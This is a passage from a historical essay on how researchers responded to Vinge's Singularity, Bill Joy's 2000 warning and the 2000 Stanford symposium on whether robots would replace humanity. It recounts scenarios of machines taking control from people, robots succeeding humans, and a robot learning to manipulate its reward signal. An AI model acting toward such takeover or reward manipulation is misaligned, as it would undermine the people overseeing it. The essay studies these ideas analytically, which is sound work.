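Hanson's invitations went well beyond that circle. He asked the physicist Freeman Dyson, the economist Hal Varian, I. J. Good, Minsky and Moravec, but none of these five sent a comment. The thirteen who did included the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist posting from Caltech. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute two years later, also took part. None of the thirteen appears to have been a mainstream AI researcher at the time. Hanson probably came closest, but by then he held a health-policy fellowship at Berkeley.

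The absence of Minsky and Moravec is weak evidence of indifference. Hanson invited 34 people and thirteen commented. If those thirteen had been drawn at random, both men would have been missing more than a third of the time. The small number of AI researchers he invited matters more, because it gave the field few chances to respond.

The comments were often critical. Hanson disputed the claim that greater intelligence would lead to faster progress. He argued that people tend to make the easiest improvements first, so later ones can get harder even as the people making them get smarter. Engineers had used better and better computers for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because their design tasks had become harder too. Max More accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would quickly produce something far better. He pointed out that scientists already had human-level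 intelligence and had not yet worked out how to raise it. Even a very fast mind would have to wait for experiments and get money and cooperation from slower people.

Finney replied to Hanson on the email list, suggesting that computers might have had little effect on growth so far because their total power was still small, and that it could exceed that of all human brains within a few decades. Hanson answered that even if this were true, present trends might lead to an economy that doubled about every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge. That is growth of about 41 percent a year, which would be extraordinary for an economy but much slower than a transformation in a month or a day.

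The software writer Alexander Chislenko argued that faster chips don't supply the new design methods needed to build better intelligence, the point that an AI researcher might have been most likely to make. If people could already model a small insect's intelligence, he wrote, a million times more computing speed would give them only "a lot of very fast insects".

Several participants objected to Vinge's claim that nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity. Bostrom thought the claim was too strong, and also harmful because people who believed it would have no reason to try to make the outcome good. He expected a superintelligence to keep whatever values its makers gave it, and he imagined one whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches. He found it hard to see why anybody would choose to build such a machine, though he said a serious mistake could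 produce unintended values. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought a superintelligence would be better than people at working out what is right, and that imposing arbitrary goals on an AI was "a hideously bad idea".

Vinge softened his claim that the future would be unknowable. His intuition was still that humans could not understand superhuman minds, but he was content to defend the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He agreed that people should speculate about such minds, and said that this would be a matter of life and death if the change came slowly. He also said that an arms race between two countries, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win, might really cause extinction.

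In his most useful reply, Vinge imagined an essayist in 2050 explaining why the Singularity had never happened. He offered a candidate law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Under that law, every doubling of computer power adds the same amount to what software can do, so exponential progress in chips produces only steady progress in programs. Vinge didn't claim that the law was true. But when he ranked his scenarios on the email list, he put a very fast Singularity first and a failure to manage complex software, the obstacle AI researchers knew best, second.

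Hanson was disappointed, and wrote on 16 September that he had been wrong to expect a focused debate. Vinge's concept seemed to him to mean little more than big changes once superhumans arrived. He added that Vinge had dramatic opinions about dates and speed but wouldn't elaborate on or defend them. This is a little harsh, since Vinge had suggested signs to watch for. Still, busy AI researchers had some reason not to look for a definite claim to test if a sympathetic critic had trouble finding one.

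### What can silence prove?

The absence of recorded responses to Vinge's essay does not show what researchers thought of it. They may not have known about it, or they may have disagreed with it or worried privately. Some may have taken it seriously but thought it unwise to say so while the field's reputation was still recovering from the unmet promises of the 1980s.

A lack of published responses supports one of these explanations over the others only if that explanation makes silence more likely. If one in fifty researchers who thought the essay wrong would publish a rebuttal, then silence is 98 percent likely from a researcher who thought it wrong and 100 percent likely from one who had never heard of it. Silence therefore hardly changes the odds between the two explanations. The one-in-fifty figure is invented, but the true figure is probably not much higher, since scientists seldom write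 papers to refute magazine essays.

A researcher's silence in one source can be misleading. Moravec sent nothing to Hanson's discussion, yet he wrote his equations about Vinge's Singularity within five months of that discussion. A reader of only Minsky's 1994 article might conclude that he had never worried about machines with their own goals, but he had described that danger ten years earlier.

The lack of written discussion is better evidence about the field as a whole than about individual researchers, because research agendas, unlike private worries, are written down. The most telling omission is therefore in AAAI's 1994 report to ARPA, which doesn't discuss how to control superhuman machines. Even so, the omission doesn't show whether the committee had considered the subject and rejected it.

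Academics were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion when somebody presented it in an academic form. Years later, the philosopher David Chalmers replied to critics in *The Singularity* and thanked contributors for 26 pieces in a symposium on his article about the subject. For the 1990s, private letters, referees' reports and interviews with people then in the field would be the best way to tell whether researchers were unaware of Vinge's argument, disagreed with it or were being cautious.

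## What did Joy argue in 2000?

Computer scientists were much more likely to listen to Bill Joy than to Vinge. As a graduate student, Joy developed the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He then co-founded Sun Microsystems, helped design its processors and worked on the programming language Java. Karin (2000), who directed a national partnership for advanced computing, pointed out that Joy had also co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee.

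Joy had no comparable record in AI. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) described himself as a generalist and admitted he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. Until 1998 he had thought of sentient robots as science fiction.

### The argument in seven steps

Joy told the story of how he became alarmed, with long detours through his childhood, Greek ideas of happiness and the Dalai Lama. Without the detours, the argument runs as follows:

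1. In the autumn of 1998 Joy was sitting in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when Ray Kurzweil joined them. All three were attending a technology conference. Kurzweil said that technology would improve faster and faster and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle objected that robots couldn't be conscious. Joy respected Kurzweil as an inventor and took the forecast seriously.
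2. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which quoted a passage about a society whose machines do everything better than people. If the machines make the decisions, people gradually become so dependent on them that switching them off would amount to suicide. If a small elite keeps control, it no longer needs everybody else and may exterminate them or keep them like domestic animals. Kurzweil named the author only on the next page: Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw "some merit in the reasoning".
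3. Joy found support for Kaczynski's argument in Moravec's *Robot*. Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America, which nearly all died out after stronger competitors arrived from the north. Robot-run industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Governments could tax the robots and support people for a while, but Joy understood Moravec to mean that robots would eventually succeed humans.
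4. Joy then asked what made the new technologies more dangerous than older ones, and his answer was self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine that copies itself can become many. He knew runaway copying from computer networks, where at worst it disables a machine or a network. In the physical world it could do much more damage.
5. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually required large-scale programs. Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) would bring mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups, who would need only knowledge.
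6. Joy saw a precedent in the atomic bomb. Robert Oppenheimer's physicists built it out of fear that Hitler would get one, but they carried on after Germany surrendered. Joy put this down mainly to momentum, since the first test was close. Plans for international control then failed and an arms race began. He thought that the developers of GNR were moving ahead just as thoughtlessly, for money and out of competition.
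7. Joy rejected two ways out. Settling other planets would abandon most people, and the danger might follow the settlers. Defensive shields might be as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop: Drexler's proposed immune system against runaway nanotechnology, for example, could attack the living world itself. The only realistic choice left, Joy concluded, was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

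### How much of the case rests on AI?

Joy's three technologies threaten people in different ways, and only one of the threats requires a machine as intelligent as a person.

| Technology | What Joy feared | When he expected it | Does it need human-level AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | Intelligent robots that copy themselves and replace people, or people who merge with machines and lose their humanity | Possible by 2030 | Yes |
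| Genetic engineering | A designed plague, released by an army, a terrorist or accident | No date, though he thought the technology already "very far along" | No |
| Nanotechnology | Self-copying devices that crowd out or destroy living things ("gray goo") | Key breakthrough quite likely by about 2020 | No |

Joy's title, his opening scene and the first three steps of his argument were about AI, but his warnings about plague and gray goo did not depend on it. An AI researcher who proved that intelligent robots were centuries away would therefore have left most of his case unanswered.

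The fifth step also fits robotics badly. Kaczynski and Moravec described whole societies changing through dependence and economic competition, with no need for a lone criminal. Kaczynski's scenario doesn't require self-replication either, since people could become just as dependent on machines built in ordinary factories. Joy had combined two arguments, one about a gradual loss of control to machines and the other about a sudden disaster that a few people could cause. In an interview for *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, Garreau's (2000) report for The Washington Post, he stressed the sudden disaster and said there was a very high risk "of one crazy person doing something very bad".

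Joy's article gives only two probabilities, and neither separates the risk of AI from the other dangers. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at at least 30 percent, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Joy added in a note that Leslie's figure would be higher for anyone who accepts the "doomsday argument", which holds that people should be reluctant to believe they live exceptionally early in human history. He acknowledged in the same note that this argument can only revise an estimate of risk reached by other means.

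### A million times more powerful

Joy based his date for the intelligent robot on a hardware forecast. He expected that by 2030 people would be able to build, in quantity, machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. A million is about 2^20, so this requires 20 doublings, which take 30 years at 18 months each.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the doubling time. If computing power doubles every 24 months instead, it will double only 15 times by 2030. Machines would then be about 33,000 times as powerful as those of 2000, and the millionfold improvement would not come until 2040.

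Joy also had to assume that the doubling would continue. Until 1999 he had thought that Moore's law might run into physical limits around 2010. Ten years of doubling every 18 months would make computers only about a hundred times as powerful. The other factor of ten thousand in his forecast depended on molecular electronics, a technology that hardly existed, in which individual atoms and molecules replace conventional transistors. Joy changed his mind after the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him in the summer of 1999 that this technology was now practical, but Joy cited no working device or measured speed.

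Joy called the hardware he expected "human-level computing power", but he gave no estimate of the brain's power to compare it with. The experts at the 1992 workshop that Vinge described had disagreed by a factor of ten million about how far computers fell short of the brain.

Davies (2000), then a graduate student in intelligent systems at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objected to Joy in *Letters to the Editor* that somebody would also have to write the software. Chislenko had made the same objection to Vinge. Davies added that much advanced AI research didn't use the full power of existing computers.

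Joy's own experience supports this objection. He had struggled throughout his career to make software reliable, and he concluded that people overestimate their ability to design things, so a future with intelligent robots would probably go worse than its enthusiasts imagined. That experience is also a reason to doubt that anyone could write the software for such robots by 2030, but Joy didn't draw that conclusion.

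A robot would also need senses and hands that work outside a laboratory, and it would have to reproduce. Joy thought it "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. The step seems much larger than that, since people are intelligent and yet no person can make a computer chip alone. A bacterium carries the machinery for copying itself, but a robot built from chips and motors would need mines, factories and power stations, or control over the people who run them. Advanced nanotechnology might remove that obstacle, but then the danger from robots would depend on a second uncertain technology.

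Joy had been more cautious six months earlier. In October 1999, he gave a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, in which he forecast a millionfold improvement in computers by 2029. But he said only that people might well create artificial intelligences exceeding their own "within the next century". The 2030 date he later gave in *Wired* falls within that period, but he offered no new evidence about AI to justify naming the earlier date.

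None of this makes the intelligent robot impossible, and Joy didn't need it to be likely. He asked whether people should proceed with great caution if their extinction was a likely "or even possible" result of their technology. A weak forecast can justify caution, but it is a much weaker reason to ask people to give up a field of research.

### Danny Hillis's answer

Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, the co-founder of Thinking Machines, which had hosted the 1992 workshop. He respected Hillis's knowledge of computing and physical science more than anyone else's. He flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Hillis and his wife, Pati, and showed them the passages that had disturbed him. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

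Joy was only partly surprised, because he remembered a quotation from Hillis in Kurzweil's book. Hillis had said that he was as fond of his body as anyone, but would take a silicon one if it let him live to 200.

According to Joy, Hillis was answering only Kurzweil's scenario, in which people merge with robots. His answer is reasonable for that scenario, since people who replace themselves one part at a time can stop when they dislike the result. But it doesn't address a plague or gray goo, which could spread too fast for anybody to get used to them. It isn't very reassuring about Kaczynski's scenario either, because there people lose control by accepting one convenient change after another. Joy was recalling a private conversation, so Hillis may well have had more to say.

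### What would researchers have had to give up?

Joy's main precedent for relinquishment was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The government had realized that such weapons took enormous effort to create but that others, including terrorists, could then easily copy them. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

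Joy admitted that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) would be harder to control because companies were developing them for commercial purposes. Inspectors would need a system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as buildings. Companies would have to reveal trade secrets, and everybody would lose some privacy. Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it.

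This remedy conflicts with his fifth step. If an individual with the right knowledge can cause a catastrophe, an inspector has to find that individual, and Joy wrote that ideas can't be put back in a box. In *Rants & Raves*, Wired's selection of letters for July 2000, a reader named Trevor Goldstein called this a paradox and suggested developing countermeasures alongside the research. Kurzweil favored "fine-grained" relinquishment in his letter, arguing that abandoning broad areas would drive them underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. Vinge liked Kurzweil's distinction but thought bans were probably bad if enforcing them required technology that nobody had relinquished.

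Joy mainly gave computer scientists reasons to stop, but he never said which AI research he wanted them to stop. A ban on robots that can build copies of themselves would have affected almost nobody in 2000, while a ban on much faster processors would have closed a large part of the computer industry, including part of Sun. He also didn't ask whether researchers could find ways to keep an intelligent machine under control. He mentioned Asimov's laws of robotics and Moravec's suggestion of laws requiring robots to be "nice", then dismissed shields against robotics in a few sentences. Vinge had at least given computer scientists a list of projects.

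Joy seems to have been unsure what relinquishment meant for his own work. He wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop his work if he came to believe that more reliable software made the world more dangerous, and that he could imagine that day coming. When Garreau asked how he would personally halt the progression, he replied, "We are tool builders. I'm trailing off here."

### The press and the profession

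News coverage began before most people could have read Joy's article. Garreau's report appeared on 12 March 2000, and Markoff (2000) followed in The New York Times the next day. That week Joy appeared on National Public Radio, *Charlie Rose*, CNN, *Good Morning America*, CNBC, Fox News and Canada's CBC, according to vLex's *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*.

*Wired* later quoted The Times of London as reporting that people were comparing the article to Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Joy had made the comparison himself in his interview with Garreau.

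Reporters often put more weight on AI than Joy did. Reuters opened with a nightmare world in which "supersmart machines force mankind into extinction", and The Globe and Mail's *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) used almost the same words. In October, Dixon (2000) still asked in a *Manifest Technology* headline whether the future would be *Star Trek* or *Terminator*. By contrast, The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) correctly identified destructive self-replication as his main concern, and complained that sensationalists had seized on the Unabomber quotation.

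Joy had expected little from his colleagues. He wrote in the article that many people who knew about the dangers were "strangely silent", and that when pressed they answered that none of this was new. On 5 April, a few days after Joy debated Moravec and others at Stanford, *Valley to Bill Joy* (Chaudhry, 2000) quoted him as saying there had been no "broad outpouring of concern within the industry". He thought ordinary people understood the point better.

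Two researchers close to AI commented in the same report. John Koza, who worked on programs that evolve by a process like natural selection, said that scientists had already discussed AI and genetic engineering in the early 1990s. Joy had complained about almost exactly this reply. Moravec said that people would turn into robots, which he considered "both inevitable and desirable". He evidently accepted much of Joy's forecast but disagreed that it was bad news.

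The letters in *Wired* were friendlier. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a message to an email list whose members had attacked the article, counted 85 responses over about ten pages and noted with disappointment that most were favorable. Ed Lazowska, who chaired computer science at the University of Washington, called the article "extraordinary". But only two of the writers, Davies and Richard Wallace, identified themselves as working in AI. Wallace, who created a chatbot called Alice, wrote that most people in robotics and AI were "barely scratching out a living" and didn't need publicity that would frighten investors. The editors printed only a sample, so the letters don't show how many AI researchers wrote in.

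According to some accounts, Joy said in April 2001 that the high-tech world had hardly responded to him. He probably said it at Stanford's business school on 5 April, in a public conversation with Katrina Heron, *Wired*'s editor in chief. Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy to speak at Stanford in April* confirms that the event was planned, but it was published beforehand and so cannot confirm the remark. Joy made a similar, better-documented complaint to Chaudhry a year earlier.

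Joy was wrong if he meant that nobody in the industry had answered him. The chief executives of Sun and Novell and the founders of 3Com and Netscape had written to *Wired*, though none of them said they would stop building anything.

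## What did the scientists at the Stanford symposium say?

On the afternoon of 1 April 2000, Joy defended his argument at a Stanford University symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Kurzweil and Moravec, the two forecasters whose books had alarmed him, also took part. Douglas Hofstadter, a professor of cognitive science at Indiana University and the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organized and moderated the symposium.

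Kurzweil's and Moravec's books were also Hofstadter's reason for calling the meeting. The announcement, which Doug Engelbart (2000) forwarded in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, described their scenarios as surrealistic and often shocking, but noted that the books were "not the works of crackpots" and that the national press had often reviewed them very favorably. Hofstadter wanted experts to treat the subject seriously. Engelbart, who had spent much of his career on what Vinge called intelligence amplification, also asked whether people would become "collectively capable enough, soon enough."

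The symposium's sponsors included Stanford's computer science and philosophy departments, its Symbolic Systems Program, and its Center for the Study of Language and Information. Admission was free. Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, written by an attendee, describes a packed lecture hall and an equally packed overflow room with live video. Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), by another attendee, puts the crowd at 700 to 800.

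Dr. Dobb's TechNetCast, a webcast for programmers, put the talks online that June. Stanford was also selling videotapes, according to *spiritual robots replace us?* (Tripathi, 2000), a post to a humanities email list. Transcripts of Moravec's and Kevin Kelly's talks are still on the web. Attendees' notes cover the other speakers, but the notes are brief and sometimes contradict each other.

### Two separate debates

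The speakers argued about how soon machines might become as intelligent as people and whether researchers should give up dangerous technologies. One attendee reported to the Extropians email list that the speakers split differently on the two questions. In the table, "not recorded" means that a speaker's position is unclear from the attendees' notes and the transcripts.

| Speaker | Background | How soon would machine intelligence come? | Should researchers relinquish dangerous technologies? |
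|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor and author | Well before 2100 | No, though he conceded a need for some caution |
| Hans Moravec | Robotics, Carnegie Mellon | In roughly 30 to 40 years | No, and nobody could stop them anyway |
| Bill Joy | Chief scientist, Sun Microsystems | Expected rapid progress | Yes |
| John Holland | Inventor of genetic algorithms | Eventually, but not by 2100 | Preferred regulation and discussion |
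| John Koza | Inventor of genetic programming | Only with much more computing power | Gave Joy some support |
| Ralph Merkle | Cryptography and nanotechnology | Not recorded | No |
| Kevin Kelly | Editor at large, *Wired* | Expected many kinds of machine mind, none of which would replace people | Not recorded |
| Frank Drake | Radio astronomer | Not recorded | Not recorded |

Drake, who led the SETI Institute's search for extraterrestrial intelligence, mostly talked about radio telescopes.

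### Kurzweil and Moravec on the next few decades

Kurzweil argued that exponential growth in computing began before the transistor. Mechanical calculators had given way to vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, each arriving as the previous technology neared its limits. He expected engineers to scan the brain and reproduce its workings in silicon. He forecast that by 2050 a $1,000 computer would be at least as powerful as all human brains combined, according to Craig Kaplan's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000).

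This forecast requires computing power to grow much faster than the usual reading of Moore's law implies. That afternoon, Koza estimated that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, so six billion brains would perform 6 × 10^24. Moravec was planning robots around computers that carried out about a billion instructions a second. If one instruction counts as one operation, the gap is about 52 doublings. Closing it by 2050 would take a doubling every eleven or twelve months. With a doubling every 18 months, it would close in about 2079. Kurzweil's date depends on his view that the doubling time was itself getting shorter.

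Moravec spent much of his talk replying to Joy, and used the rest to discuss the future of robots, from factory vehicles to household machines. According to the transcript in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he recalled that in 1979 the Stanford Cart, an experimental robot, took about five hours to cross thirty meters of a cluttered room. He said a computer running a billion instructions a second could by then build a three-dimensional map of a robot's surroundings about once a second. He considered such a computer roughly equivalent to a guppy's brain. This estimate assumed that efficient code could do the job of a few hundred neurons at a time, for example by finding the edges in an image. Simulating every neuron, as Kurzweil proposed, would take more computing power.

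Moravec expected a self-guiding vacuum cleaner before 2010, then four generations of general-purpose robots. The first, perhaps as early as 2010, would be about as capable as a lizard and run a separate program for each chore. The second, about ten years later, would learn from good and bad results, as a mouse does. The third would rehearse its actions in a simulation of the world, and the fourth would add abstract reasoning. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale before 2010, but general-purpose household robots did not.

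Moravec also described how these machines would learn to behave. The third generation would model people's feelings, because a robot that upset its owner would receive a negative signal and avoid repeating the action. Moravec was sketching a way to make a machine do what people want, which Vinge's list of projects lacked. But he presented it as a feature of a household product, and he didn't ask what would happen if a more intelligent machine learned to manipulate the signal.

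### Koza's brain-seconds

Koza had more direct experience of making computers write programs. In genetic programming, a computer starts with a population of random programs, scores each on a task, and breeds new ones from the best. Koza (2000) presented the method as "automatic programming" that spring in *Human-competitive machine intelligence by means of genetic programming*, published in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. At Stanford he described runs that had evolved circuit designs people had previously patented.

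He measured the computation needed for such results in "brain-seconds". He took the brain to have about 10^12 neural connections, each able to process information in about a millisecond, so one brain-second is 10^15 operations. His experiments began to produce results comparable to human performance when they used one to three brain-seconds, according to Kaplan's notes. A personal computer performing 100 million operations a second would need almost four months to complete one brain-second.

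Koza concluded that evolving the equivalent of a human mind would take far more computing power. As a rough illustration, if a program needed twenty years of brain activity, or about 630 million seconds, a computer would have to be about 630 million times faster to finish in the same four months. Reaching that speed would take 29 doublings, or about 44 years at 18 months each. Nobody knew whether twenty years of brain activity was the right measure. Biological evolution took vastly longer, while a better method than genetic programming might need much less. Koza's count of connections was also low by common estimates, and a brain with a hundred times as many would add another ten years.

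Some listeners did not think the barrier was so large. Billy Brown, whom Robert Bradbury quoted on the Extropians list a few days later, pointed out that somebody was already building an experimental machine capable of 10^15 operations a second, for about $100 million. He thought AI researchers might get time on comparable machines within a decade or so. Kurzweil said of his own speech-recognition software that a program has to learn a skill only once, and after that anybody can copy it. Copying makes a finished mind cheap to reproduce, but it does not remove the cost of producing the first one.

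### Holland's case against relying on hardware

Holland was the panel's main skeptic about timing. His genetic algorithms evolve solutions to a problem by selection and recombination. Husbands, who interviewed him in 2006, counted them among the "foundation stones" of evolutionary computing. Koza's genetic programming applies the same idea to whole programs.

Holland's main objection was that "progress in software has not followed Moore's law". Kurzweil claimed that something like Moore's law applied to software too. One attendee recalled that when Holland questioned him, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools. Holland also asked Joy how much operating systems had improved in thirty years, and Joy replied that the function of an operating system was fixed. That is a fair answer about operating systems, but it doesn't explain where the software for an intelligent robot would come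 from. Jaron Lanier published a related argument about software later that year.

Holland thought that researchers lacked a theory of intelligence to guide what they built. Even with genetic algorithms, he said, it was often unclear how to score the candidates or what environment to train them in. He compared AI to fusion power, where decades of expensive work had produced little because, in his view, the theory was inadequate. He added that forecasts for thirty years ahead had always been wrong unless a strong theory supported them. This rule counts against Kurzweil and Moravec, but also against Holland's own forecast that machine intelligence would not arrive by 2100, since he had no theory to support it either.

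### Would a bigger Go board defeat Moore's law?

Holland illustrated his point about hardware with Go, a board game in which players place stones on a grid. Adding rows and columns makes the number of possible positions grow exponentially, and he argued that this growth cancels out the exponential gains in computer speed.

The standard Go board has 19 × 19 lines, or 361 points, and each point can be empty, black or white. There are therefore at most 3^361 positions, about 10^172, some of which the rules forbid. Adding one row and one column makes 400 points and raises the upper bound by a factor of 3^39, or about four billion billion. A computer that had to examine every position would need to be faster by the same factor to finish in the same time. That takes about 62 doublings in speed, or about 93 years of Moore's law at 18 months per doubling.

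The Slashdot attendee reported that Holland said Go has about 10^30 times as many positions as chess. That seems far too low, because estimates are usually below 10^50 for chess and about 10^170 for Go, which would make the ratio at least 10^120. Either Holland or the attendee may have made the mistake, but the correct figure would have strengthened Holland's example.

The argument is weak because a good player does not need to examine every position. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov three years earlier without coming close to enumerating the positions in chess. It looked some moves ahead along many lines of play, then scored the results. The number of positions such a search examines depends on how many moves are available at each turn and how far ahead the program looks. On an empty board, going from 19 × 19 to 20 × 20 raises the number of available moves by about 11 percent. A search of every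 line ten moves deep would then examine about 2.8 times as many positions. Moore's law would make up that difference in a little over two years instead of 93.

Go was still a good example in 2000. Even the standard board offers many more moves per turn than chess, and programmers had no reliable way to score a position, so Deep Blue's method of searching worked badly. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. It used neural networks to pick out promising moves and estimate who was winning, so it searched only a tiny share of the possible sequences of moves. According to Zimmerman, in *What next for the computer Go program?*, it had learned from 30 million positions in human games and then from playing against itself. Those 30 million are a negligible fraction of the possible positions on a standard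 board.

AlphaGo refutes the claim that a growing number of positions must cancel out the gains from hardware, but not Holland's broader view that progress depends on better methods. AlphaGo needed computers much faster than those of 2000, but they would have been of little use for Go without a way to learn which positions to ignore. Holland also thought that the problems a lizard faces are much more complicated than chess or Go, and success at a game with fixed rules and a clear winner doesn't show that a computer could handle them.

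### Should researchers stop?

Joy's talk followed his article closely. He warned of "knowledge of mass destruction" and asked the audience to "avoid the democratization of evil", meaning that not everyone should have the power to kill on a huge scale. One attendee thought Joy put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 percent. Joy mentioned arms-control treaties and strict liability for companies as possible restraints. Slashdot's attendee found him extremely compelling but couldn't tell what form the restraint should take.

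Moravec replied that society could develop defenses. Dynamite had spread everywhere because people could teach each other how to make it, he said, and society had evolved ways to deal with its misuse, much as animals evolved immune systems. If somebody released an engineered disease, it might cause "considerable damage", but perhaps a thousand times as many people would then work on stopping it as had created it. He said that nanotechnology might defeat biological weapons, and that people could escape disease by becoming non-biological.

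The comparison with dynamite leaves out self-replication, which worried Joy most. A contagious disease keeps spreading while people work to stop it, so having a thousand times as many defenders helps only if they finish in time.

Moravec's stronger argument was that the possibility of stopping these technologies was "essentially zero", because they needed no special materials and each small improvement gave a company an advantage over its competitors. Vinge had similarly argued that competition would defeat any ban.

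Merkle attacked relinquishment most directly. He had been one of the inventors of public-key cryptography in the 1970s, and by 2000 he mainly studied nanotechnology, as his list of publications shows. According to Kaplan's notes, he gave three reasons against relinquishment:

- without research, people would not understand the technology, and misinformation would spread;
- "bad guys" would get it anyway;
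- it could save lives.

He also distinguished accidents from deliberate misuse. To prevent accidents, he proposed a "broadcast architecture", in which tiny machines receive their instructions from outside instead of carrying a full set as living cells do. Without the signal, they could not keep copying themselves. Freitas and Merkle (2004) later wrote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that this design, and another that makes machines depend on special materials, would "eliminate almost any possibility" of copying outside a controlled setting. The broadcast architecture is a concrete answer to the accidental release of gray goo, but it doesn't stop somebody from deliberately building a weapon without the safeguard.

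### Does the technology favor attackers or defenders?

On deliberate misuse, Merkle wanted to know whether nanotechnology would favor attackers, as nuclear weapons do, or defenders, as castles did. He thought nobody could answer without more research. In Slashdot's version, Joy then asked which side biological weapons favored, and Merkle replied, "I'm not sure," which the attendee found embarrassing. In Ceptual Institute's version, Joy asked about nanotechnology itself, and Merkle avoided giving a clear answer.

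The question was a good one if it was about biological weapons, because researchers had studied disease for more than a century and Merkle still didn't know whether attack or defense had the advantage. A few more years of research on nanotechnology might not answer the same question before somebody built a weapon. But Merkle's uncertainty was also reasonable. As one Slashdot reader pointed out, nature contains no perfect immune system and no microbe that always wins.

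Another reader, who wrote as though he had been in the hall, described a show of hands. About half the audience raised their hands when Joy asked who thought nanotechnology favored offense, and about a third did so for defense. Merkle then asked who thought more study was needed to find out, and more than two-thirds raised their hands. If nobody voted for both offense and defense, at least half the audience must have picked a side and also agreed that more study was needed. Many people therefore had an opinion they didn't fully trust. The counts were informal estimates and the audience was self-selected, so the vote is weak evidence of what scientists in general believed.

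Merkle developed his case in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2001. In an excerpt in Foresight Institute's *Merkle in Spectrum*, he argued that nanotechnology could help detect and block attacks, and that self-copying factories could "rapidly churn out the needed defenses in huge quantities". Such factories could presumably produce weapons just as quickly, so his original question about offense and defense remains open.

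Holland took a middle position on relinquishment. He thought the Manhattan Project had raised the same kinds of danger, and he favored setting up bodies to regulate the work and promote discussion of its risks. Most of all, he wanted to avoid mistakes too big to recover from. Koza apparently gave Joy some support, but the attendee who reported this didn't explain what Koza wanted researchers to give up.

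Kurzweil made fun of Joy by reading out an invented press release in which Joy announced that he was stopping all hardware and software development. Less than half an hour later, according to Ceptual Institute, Kurzweil conceded that completely unrestrained development was probably naive and that some caution was wise. This position was close to the "fine-grained" relinquishment he proposed in his letter to *Wired*.

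### Kelly's answer to the title

Kelly was the only speaker who set out to answer the symposium's question word by word, and his answer was "no way". In the transcript, *Spiritual Robots*, Kelly (2000) argued that one species rarely replaces another, that new species usually fit in among existing ones, and that most extinctions have other causes, such as comets. He expected machines to fill a million specialized niches similarly. His pocket calculator was already better at arithmetic than anyone in the room, and nobody felt threatened by it.

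Moravec had drawn the opposite conclusion from biology in *Robot*, where he compared people to South America's marsupials. Kelly's point about most extinctions doesn't rule out such a case. His calculator is also a weak comparison for a machine that can do almost every human job, and he guessed that technology would eventually do whatever humans do.

Kelly accepted that people would lose control of robots, as parents lose control of their children, and he wanted to train the robots to be good citizens first. In the written version, The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he explained that this meant instilling values so that robots could make responsible decisions. He didn't propose a method.

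### Whom did the panel represent?

Slashdot's attendee noticed that nobody on the panel seemed to doubt that intelligent machines would eventually be possible. Hofstadter admitted that this was partly because he had invited no serious naysayers. He didn't want to spend the afternoon debating whether a machine could be conscious. That was reasonable for a discussion about consequences, but the speakers' agreement is therefore no evidence of agreement among scientists. John Searle, who had argued with Kurzweil in the hotel bar, would have disagreed with the panel.

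The panel was also unrepresentative of AI research. Moravec came from one of the field's leading robotics laboratories, and Hofstadter had written about computer models of analogy. Holland and Koza worked in evolutionary computing, a neighboring field with its own methods. Nobody represented statistical language research, Bayesian networks or planning, which made up much of mainstream AI in the 1990s. John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, was a professor in the computer science department that helped sponsor the event, but he was not on the panel.

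Foresight Institute called the symposium the best debate on machine intelligence "seen in academia in years". Foresight was not a neutral judge, since it existed to promote nanotechnology and Merkle was affiliated with it. An anonymous Slashdot reader complained about "wrong speakers". The reader wrote that many researchers in neural networks, machine learning and robotics had chosen their careers because they expected to build intelligent machines within their lifetimes, and suggested asking them. If the reader was right, a more representative panel might have been more optimistic about timing than Holland and Koza were.

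## What objections did computer scientists publish against Joy?

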